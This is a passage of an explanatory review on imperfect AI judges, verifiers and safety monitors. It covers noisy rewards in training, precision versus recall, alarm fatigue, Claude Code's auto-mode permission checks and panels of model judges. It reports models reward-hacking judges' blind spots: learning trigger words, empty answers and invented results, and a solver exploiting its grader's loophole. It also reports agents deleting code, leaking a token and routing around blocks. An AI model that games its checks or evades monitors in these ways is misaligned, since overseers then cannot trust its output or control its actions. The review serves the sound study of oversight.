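Reinforcement learning can do better than this limit if the judge's mistakes are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case where every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every right answer has the same chance of a false alarm. They found that the direction of learning depends only on J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. If *p* is the share of wrong answers to a problem, then:

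rate of change of *p* = −η × (J ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, because right answers pass more often than wrong ones and get more reward on average. A low but positive J slows this down without changing the end result. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse.

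Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards, and its performance improved or got worse as the theory predicted. Missed errors did more harm than false alarms, however. According to *Checking the Checkers*, with J at 0.3 the model scored 14.6 when most of the mistakes were missed errors and 16.0 when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

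The judge in the example has a J of 0.4. If its misses were random, the theory predicts that the model would eventually get almost every answer right. But the judge catches every error of one kind and none of the other, so J is effectively 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second. Training removes the first kind, but nothing in the judge's feedback would reduce the second.

Training could even make the errors the judge misses more common. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several types of correct answer earn the same reward, the type that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. An undetected error earns that reward too. If the same rule holds for these errors, training would make a particular undetected mistake nearly universal on any problem where it starts out more common than the right answer.

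Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested consistent mistakes directly. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer perfectly, and then gave the checker specific faults:

- **Rejecting correct answers that used a common format.** The models dropped the format and then learned almost as well as with a perfect checker, only later.
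- **Accepting answers that were nearly right.** By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all attempts then earned the full reward, and the models stopped improving.
- **Accepting any answer that contained a particular word.** The result depended on the word. With one, the models added it to otherwise normal working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. With another, they picked up a habit of inventing results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

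The checker's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even if the checker initially missed very few errors. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer stopped the model from improving. A checker that accepted them on only one side missed fewer errors, but the model's accuracy collapsed. A judge with higher recall can therefore produce a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the damage from a trigger word depended on how often the models used it before training and how far above average the answers containing it scored.

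Occasional access to a perfect checker helped only partly. Using it on every tenth step meant that models that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models kept producing the trigger.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms also harm training, though usually less than missed errors. If only one of a model's eight answers to a problem is right and the judge flags it, all eight score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. These losses can fall mostly on hard problems, where right answers are rare. One judge in *Checking the Checkers* wrongly flagged 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

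*Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based checkers were correct. Repairing such mistakes during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* tested a similar repair. A small language model rechecked some of the rejected answers, which raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

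Consistent false alarms can also change how a model writes. When a checker rejected every correct answer in English, the model started answering in Chinese. A judge that flags any unsupported statement might train a model to hedge everything. Still, a model can often satisfy an overly strict judge while giving right answers, whereas a judge that misses errors can give full reward to wrong ones.

### Training with model judges

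Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison of a weak and a strong language-model judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many the judge considered met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the strong one was gpt-oss-120B, and all other settings were the same.

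A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. A missed error here is a criterion that the judge credits although the answer doesn't meet it. On answers written before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the credits the model had gained since the previous check were rejected by all three panel members.

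| Judge used in training | New medical credits rejected | New science credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Larger models trained with the weak judge showed the same growth in wrongly given credits.

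The kinds of mistake the judge made barely changed during training. In about a third of them, it accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, it credited something the answer had left unsaid or unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a merely relevant passage. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions. Training therefore seems to have produced more of the errors the judge already missed, as in the 62.5% example, rather than new kinds.

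The panel's three members are also language models, so they may all miss the same errors. The strong judge also could not make up for gaps in the criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when judges compared whole answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The criteria mostly rewarded completeness, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

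Other judges have failed more abruptly. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed because the model learned to give answers with almost no content, which the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the patterns that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but a new search found other patterns that still sometimes fooled it.

### Evidence that imperfect judges are good enough

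Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much more tolerance for incorrect rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, using test results as the reward, and sometimes reversed the results for all the attempts at a problem. When they reversed results up to 20% of the time, the average score stayed within one point of clean training, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The runs varied enough that the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

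Reversing all the results in a group reverses the training signal from that group. If this happens 30% of the time, the reversed signals cancel some of the correct ones, and on average 40% of the original signal remains. Its direction is still correct, as in the theory of Rad and colleagues. Reversing individual results was more harmful, causing a loss of 3 to 5 points at a rate of 10%.

In these experiments, the grading mistakes were also redrawn each time the model saw a problem. No wrong answer was sure to pass, so the model had nothing consistent to exploit. Plesner and colleagues state that they did not model persistent blind spots.

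In another experiment, language models that predicted whether the code would pass replaced the tests. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with real test results raised its score to a peak of 0.900. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised it nearly as high, to 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Even with the weaker judge, the model ended much better than it started, though stopping earlier would have given a better result. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the judges differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to missed errors alone.

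Consistent misses don't always lead to exploitation either. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, incomplete tests for programming problems inflated the training reward by more than 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The share of faulty programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the model had evidently not learned to exploit the incomplete tests.

*Checking the Checkers* concludes from 58 studies that the result of training depends less on how often the judge is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the errors the judge misses. This explains most of the apparent contradictions between studies. Accuracy still matters. In one set of experiments, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one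 from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, and none covered the work of agents. It is unknown how far the conclusion applies to the largest models.

### When a solver and a grader agree on a wrong proof

A model can also adapt to a judge while working on a single problem, without any training. In many systems for proving theorems, a solver writes a proof, a grader lists its flaws, and the solver revises it until the grader accepts it. The solver and the grader are often the same model. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes how this process can settle on a proof that both accept although it is badly wrong.

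Their main example is an earlier system that other researchers tested on 30 olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks in five separate calls. A second grader, which had a human solution to compare them with, judged most of these proofs completely wrong. Human experts put the system's accuracy at 24%.

Dang and colleagues suggest that each round of revision removes the flaws the grader can find, until the rest look like minor slips. This is the same selection as in the 62.5% example, applied to drafts of one proof. They also found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions, so a shared blind spot is not the whole explanation. Either way, five agreeing verdicts were weak evidence that the proof was correct, because the revisions had continued until that grader approved.

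Graders can make similar mistakes without any revision. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader built on OpenAI's o3 sometimes treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. It misgraded 28.9% of o3's own solutions, a higher rate than for any other writer. Some of these marks were too low and others too high, so the result is only weak evidence that the grader shares o3's blind spots as a writer.

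To break the agreement, Dang and colleagues extract the doubtful claims from a proof and have fresh copies of the model try to prove both each claim and its opposite. These copies never see the original argument, so it cannot persuade them. If one proves the opposite, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach. Their full system more than doubled the earlier system's accuracy on the same base model, although it also changed the grading.

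### Why OpenAI separates training checks from code review

OpenAI uses different judges for training its coding models and for reviewing code in everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the training judges should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. These judges can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the programmer wanted. The deployed reviewer lacks that information, and it favours precision because people must deal with its flags.

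The preference for oversensitive checks makes sense in the 62.5% example. Suppose a lower threshold lets the judge catch 40 of the 50 errors but also makes it flag 20 of the 50 right answers. Then 30 of the 40 answers that pass are right, or 75%. The developer loses half the training data but can usually generate more. If the judge has no evidence of the remaining errors, however, lowering the threshold further will only discard more right answers.

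Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one judge for both training and review could make it fail at both. A model trained to satisfy an oversensitive judge may start writing overly cautious or stylised code, which is harder to review and frustrates users. The selection effect is another reason to use separate judges, because after training against a judge, a model's remaining errors are disproportionately ones that judge misses, and it will catch fewer of them in review.

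OpenAI's reviewer and code generator share an underlying model, so their blind spots may be too similar to avoid this problem. Trębacz and colleagues say they are watching for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks.

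## Which costs more, a false alarm or a missed error?

OpenAI's training judges and its code reviewer use different thresholds because a false alarm does more harm when a programmer has to deal with it. Decision theory has a simple rule for setting the right threshold from the harm each kind of mistake does.

### The flagging rule

Call the probability that an output contains an error *p*. Flagging the output risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Passing it risks a missed error, with an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed error. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

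*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the rule this way and credits it to Elkan, whose *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) examines decisions in which different mistakes carry different penalties. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) calculates in a discussion of cancer treatment. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so a judge should flag an output even when it estimates a 94% chance that the output is sound.

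The rule also implies that a developer should lower a threshold only if the number of extra false alarms per extra error caught is less than the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, each extra error caught must bring fewer than 20 extra false alarms.

Applying the rule directly requires trustworthy probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a threshold based on costs fails when a model is overconfident. A language model's stated confidence may be useless for this purpose, as Qwen's was in Chen and colleagues' restaurant tests.

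A developer can choose a threshold without relying on the judge's probabilities by trying several on labelled outputs and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. But the labelled outputs must include the errors that judges usually miss, and errors must be about as common in them as in real work.

### OpenAI's case for precision

Trębacz and colleagues argue that safeguards often fail because they are impractical, even when they are technically sound. If a code reviewer is slow or noisy, programmers will bypass it, and then it catches nothing. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that programmers would trust. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

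value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The cost saved is the damage the bug would have done. The programmer pays the cost of checking whether the comment is right or wrong, and a wrong comment may do further harm, such as prompting a needless change. The value is positive when:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

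If checking took no time, this would be the same as the flagging rule. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a wrong comment wastes another 10, and catching the bug would save five hours. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than a 6% chance of being right. If fixing the problem would save only five minutes, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should not post the comment even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

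Checking can also take much longer than 10 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues hired experienced engineers to grade the reviewer's comments, but the engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz once thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and needed an hour's work to discover that it was right. If checking takes an hour, the threshold in the five-hour example rises from 6% to 23%.

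The reviewer has done well on the measures OpenAI tracks. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to them were positive. They also reported that fewer merged changes needed later bug fixes, but gave no figure.

### When errors are rare

Precision matters more as errors get rarer. Suppose one output in a thousand is faulty, and a judge has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Among 10,000 outputs, it catches 9 of the 10 errors and raises about 200 false alarms, so its precision is about 4%. If each flag takes 10 minutes to check, people spend about 35 hours finding 9 errors, or nearly four hours per error.

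The judge is still useful for safety, because it leaves only one error among about 9,800 passed outputs. But it raises 22 false alarms for each error it catches, so checking its flags is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 22 false alarms. If 5% of outputs contained errors, it would raise fewer than one false alarm for every two errors caught, and checking its flags would be worthwhile even if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

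### Alarm fatigue

The calculations so far count only the time each false alarm wastes. On that basis, a reviewer could often justify posting comments that are probably wrong, as in the example with the 6% threshold. OpenAI's stricter setting makes more sense if false alarms also make people pay less attention to later flags.

In the earlier example, the judge had a recall of 40% and people recognised 80% of the errors it flagged, so together they caught 32% of all errors. If the developer raises the judge's recall to 60%, but the extra false alarms make people recognise only half of the flagged errors, together they catch 30%, slightly fewer than before.

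Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false, and nurses in intensive care respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some ignore the alarms or switch them off. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a 2005–2006 survey in which 78% of more than 1,300 hospital staff agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, but that count does not show how many resulted from fatigue.

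Anthropic has studied a similar problem in Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

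Alarm fatigue would produce this decline, but most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed their own projects. Those who had seen 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who had seen only a few. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

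The evidence from code review is more mixed. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Among those who answered questions about AI review, 42% reported seeing nitpicking comments at least half the time, and 35% reported seeing inaccurate ones that often. One developer said early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. Another stopped his review agent from posting by itself after colleagues complained, and now sorts through its comments first. But only 4% of developers mostly ignored AI comments, and 78% thought AI had improved their reviews.

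People may also ignore a tool for reasons other than false alarms. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, a conventional program that looks for bugs in code without running it. At first, Infer produced a list of bugs every night, and engineers assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the Infer team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When Infer instead commented on new code during review, its false alarm rate stayed the same, but developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. Developers explained that the nightly reports had interrupted other work and often concerned code no longer relevant to them.

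### The case for recall

Some mistakes do so much damage that even a slight suspicion justifies a flag. If a false alarm takes one minute and a missed error destroys 40 hours of work, the rule justifies flagging anything with more than about a 0.04% chance of being an error. Missed errors do the most harm relative to false alarms when nobody can undo the damage. Missing a bug does little harm if a later test will probably catch it, but a deleted database with no backup can't be restored. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists past incidents in which agents deleted remote copies of code, uploaded an engineer's access token, or tried to alter a production database.

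A low threshold is also easier to justify when a second check takes little effort and can remove most of the false alarms. Breast screening programmes call back many healthy women for each cancer they find, because further tests can settle most doubtful cases and a missed cancer may go untreated. Intensive care monitors also raise many false alarms, but a busy nurse has to check them.

In Claude Code's auto mode, models do both checks. The first judge gives a quick yes or no and is told to block an action if in doubt. The second reasons at greater length, but only about actions the first one blocked. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

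| | False alarm rate | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both judges | 0.4% | 17% |

Only 52 actions were dangerous, so the true share missed by the full system could be from about 9% to 30%. Still, the second judge clearly removes most false alarms and probably lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second judge prevents roughly 800 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through.

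That may not be a good trade-off if false alarms do little enough harm. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. Deleting a production database could easily do more harm than 800 retries, which would favour using the first judge alone. But after 20 blocks in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. False alarms alone would trigger this after about 235 actions at a false alarm rate of 8.5%, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Using the first judge alone would therefore bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

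A model is not always a reliable second check. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound code review comments from plausible but wrong ones. The best judge, a model trained for the task, was right 76.6% of the time, and GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, was right about 70% of the time. Since 64% of the comments in the full collection are sound, a judge that accepted every comment would score about 64% on a test with the same mix. Using one of these models to filter a noisy reviewer's comments would leave many false ones and might remove some that identify real bugs.

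In code review, developers can estimate how many more unhelpful comments come with higher recall. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 bugs for *CR-Bench* that had entered open-source projects and needed fixing later. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it and asked models to review that change. One version of the reviewer made a single pass, and another went back over the code to look for bugs it had missed. A separate model then sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other useful suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

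| Model | Bugs caught in one pass | Bugs caught with the second look | Extra noise comments per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 (27%) | 57 (33%) | about 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32 (18%) | 48 (28%) | about 35 |

If dismissing a noise comment takes 10 minutes, reviewers spend under three hours per extra bug found with GPT-5.2 and nearly six with GPT-5 mini. Of the 174 bugs, 93% were of medium or high severity, so the time could well be worth spending with GPT-5.2. However, this estimate leaves out alarm fatigue, and GPT-5.2 also made about 375 fewer useful suggestions of other kinds when it took the second look.

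*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own cautious reviewer with several versions of Claude Code. The cautious reviewer had a recall of 12% to 20%, so it missed at least 80% of the known issues, and its precision was 25% to 38%. The most sensitive versions of Claude Code had a recall of 23% to 29% and a precision of 7% to 8%. At the middle of each range, these versions raised almost 30 extra comments that matched no known issue for each extra issue they found. Some of those comments may have been valid, but a developer would still have to read them all.

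### Why false alarms get more attention than missed errors

Users notice a false alarm as soon as they check it, and they can dismiss it or complain. They usually discover a missed error only when it causes trouble, and even then they may not connect it with the judge. A developer who adjusts a judge in response to complaints will therefore hear much more about its false alarms than about its missed errors.

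The usual measures of success have the same bias. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, and programmers act on the 60 that are right. The developer then raises the threshold for commenting, and the reviewer makes only 20 comments, 18 of them right. The share of comments acted on rises from 60% to 90%, even though the reviewer now misses 42 bugs that it used to catch.

Pereira and colleagues' results show how large this gap can be. In a single pass, 84% of GPT-5.2's comments were useful in some way, but it missed 127 of the 174 bugs. With the second look, it caught ten more bugs, but the share of useful comments fell to 66%. A team that could see only the comments would probably prefer the single pass, even though it missed more bugs.

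OpenAI's figures of 52.7% and 80% also cover only the comments its reviewer made. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and neither figure measures errors in the other 64%. The number of later bug fixes is more relevant to recall, since missed bugs would raise that number. But the number may also have fallen because the models writing the code improved, or because programmers tested the code better.

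The share of comments acted on isn't a perfect measure of precision either. A programmer may dismiss a correct comment that would take an hour to understand, or follow a wrong one. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had seen coworkers introduce problems by following wrong comments. Infer's fix rate rose from near zero to over 70% without any change in its false alarm rate.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they risk favouring what they can measure over what matters most in the worst case. Their offline test covers only known problems, so it can't show whether new ones the reviewer reports are real. They also warn that programmers may rely too much on a clean review.

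Developers who read the code themselves do notice some of the errors the AI missed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most common complaint about AI comments was that they did not catch all the important issues, which 54% of developers said happened at least half the time. But 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 46% said they worried at least half the time that their review was inadequate after relying on AI. As people read less of the code, they will notice fewer of the errors the AI misses.

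### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of precision and recall can both accept the flagging rule, but they disagree about the numbers that go into it. A single company may favor precision for some tasks and recall for others. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that engineers tolerated more false alarms from a tool that looked for security and privacy flaws than from one that looked for crashes. A missed security flaw could expose users' data, and an on-call security engineer could handle reports during code review. OpenAI likewise lets programmers adjust its reviewer's threshold for different parts of a code base.

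The harm a false alarm does depends most on who or what handles the flag. A programmer loses time and may pay less attention to the next comment, whereas an agent can retry an action, and a training program can discard an answer, without getting tired. So evidence about a judge whose flags go to people doesn't settle how sensitive a judge should be when its flags go to another model.

Whether a judge's flags are worth checking can depend on the base rate, even when both sides agree on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The flags of the judge with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate are then clearly worth checking if 5% of outputs are faulty, but not if only 0.1% are.

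A team often has to estimate the base rate from the errors it has found. If its judge and reviewers miss most errors, the team will underestimate the base rate and may set the threshold too high. The judge will then miss even more errors, which will seem to confirm that errors are rare.

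## Can a judge catch more without raising too many false alarms?

Lowering a judge's threshold raises both its recall and its false alarm rate. Another method is better only if it catches more errors than a lower threshold would at the same false alarm rate. The simplest method to try is running the judge several times and combining the verdicts.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose the judge in the example, with a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2%, reads all 10,000 outputs five times, and each run is independent of the others. A majority vote flags an output when at least three runs flag it. For a faulty output, the chance of this is:

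10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 32%

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five flags. Recall drops from 40% to 32% because an average error gets only two flags in five runs. A majority vote raises recall only if a single run already catches more than half of the errors.

Under the any-flag rule, one flag is enough to reject an output. Over eight independent runs, recall is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%, and the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%.

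| Rule | Errors caught (of 500) | False alarms | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 200 | 190 | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| Majority of five runs | 159 | 1 | 32% | under 0.01% | over 99% |
| At least one flag in eight runs | 492 | 1,418 | 98% | 15% | 26% |
| At least two flags in eight runs | 447 | 98 | 89% | 1% | 82% |

If a judge's runs were independent, anyone willing to pay for eight of them could get a much better judge by requiring at least two flags. This rule would beat a single run on every measure, because most real errors would get several flags, while false alarms would rarely fall on the same output twice.

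### Why repeated runs gain less than this

Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran each judge several times on questions asking which of two responses was better. They measured the correlation between the runs' errors, which is 0 for independent runs and 1 for runs that always err together. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

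To predict how well a vote would do, Yang and colleagues gave each question its own probability of a correct verdict. The higher the correlation between runs, the more questions have a probability close to 0 or 1, so repeated runs give the same verdict. Typically, these predictions were within one percentage point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed the runs were independent were off by 8 or 9 points.

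In the same model, correlation between runs lowers the recall of the any-flag rule in the example. At a correlation of 0.7, eight runs reach a recall of 59% instead of 98%, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. At 0.95, they reach only 43%. Assuming bell curves of equal width, a single run with a lower threshold would have a recall of about 51% at the same 3.8% false alarm rate. So at a correlation of 0.7, eight times the computation adds about 8 points of recall over lowering the threshold, which takes no extra computation.

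The correlation may be lower on longer work, where a judge can look in different places each time. Repetition helped o3 on SPOT's published papers but barely helped GPT-5.5 on research proofs.

Extra runs also give people more to read. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists 10 possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a paper's critical error. Ten runs would produce about 100 issues for a person to check. Even if the runs were independent, there would be a 35% chance that none of them found the critical error.

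Asking a judge to look again for new errors has a similar drawback. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the real errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03 and the false findings from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight extra false findings for each extra real one. On one item, the reviewer found three real errors in the first round. In the second it reported seven more, but only one was real, and the others included style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. A judge asked for new errors seems to report some whether or not any remain.

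However, some apparent false alarms are correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applied the any-flag rule to olympiad proofs and then examined the rejected proofs that were labeled correct in the test. When the judge was GPT-5 mini or a stronger model, most of these proofs did contain a critical error, so their labels were wrong. Smaller models rejected many proofs without good reason. The any-flag rule may therefore reduce a strong judge's precision less than the published labels suggest.

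The rule for combining checks can matter more than the checks themselves. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look up cited papers in several databases to find citations that are wrong or invented. Flagging a citation when at least one database had no match gave a false alarm rate of 72.9%, presumably because no database lists every paper. Flagging it only when no database had a match cut the rate to 4.9% with the same lookups, but caught fewer bad citations. One tool recovered the lost recall by also looking for records that contradicted the citation, which provided evidence that more votes on the same lookups could not have supplied. It caught 82% of the bad citations with a false alarm rate of 5.1%.

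### Panels of different models

If one model repeats its own mistakes, several models from different companies might not. A common way to test this is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ]

Here *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges can't raise that above 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

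In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) assembled a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

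Weighting the judges' votes in smarter ways closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli let the weighting method use the correct answers. The gap may be smaller on tasks with clearer answers, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They then compared several panels on 400 questions that asked which of two responses was better.

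| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models, the error correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as among Google's models (0.40). Between a leading model and an open one, it was only 0.07.

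A mixed panel therefore has the most effective votes, but it was not the most accurate. The three strongest judges did better without the open models, because the open models' votes, though independent, were often wrong. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were not much more accurate than the open ones, and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Mixing strong and weak judges seems to help only when the weak ones are nearly as good.

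Even a judge with a different design may fail on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the most confident errors that one of them, Jev, made in tasks such as grading essays and dialogue, ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these answers may count as errors only because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge would miss them for the same reason.

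Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades, in which the decision model handles every item and passes the ones it is unsure about to a language model. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Cascades were more useful for saving money, since they often matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost.

These panel studies mostly report accuracy on choices and ratings, not recall on errors. But a shared miss has the same consequence in either case, because no voting rule can catch an error that nobody on the panel flagged.

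### When a few judges can overrule the rest

*Beyond Consensus* reports recall for a panel of fourteen models that judged feedback other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges rarely objected to invalid feedback, so a majority vote identified only 19.2% of it. With a minority veto, in which four objections are enough to reject the feedback, recall rose to 30.9% and the false alarm rate was 4.5%.

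That is still low for fourteen judges. If each had a recall of 20% and they erred independently, at least one of them would object to 96% of the invalid feedback. But all fourteen missed about 26% of it, so rejecting feedback whenever any judge objected could have caught at most about 74%. That rule would also have raised many false alarms, because only 58% of the valid feedback was accepted by every judge, although some of the other 42% had missing verdicts rather than objections.

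One of the fourteen, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback by itself, with a false alarm rate of 16.2%. Its d′ works out to about 1.1, compared with 1.2 for the minority veto. The panel was only slightly better than this one judge at telling valid feedback from invalid, and most of the difference in their results comes from the threshold for flagging feedback as invalid.

*Beyond Consensus* also proposes a correction for a developer who wants to know how often a model is wrong, without needing to know which outputs are wrong. The share of outputs a judge flags depends on its two rates and the base rate:

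share flagged = recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

If the developer knows the judge's recall and false alarm rate, the base rate follows:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

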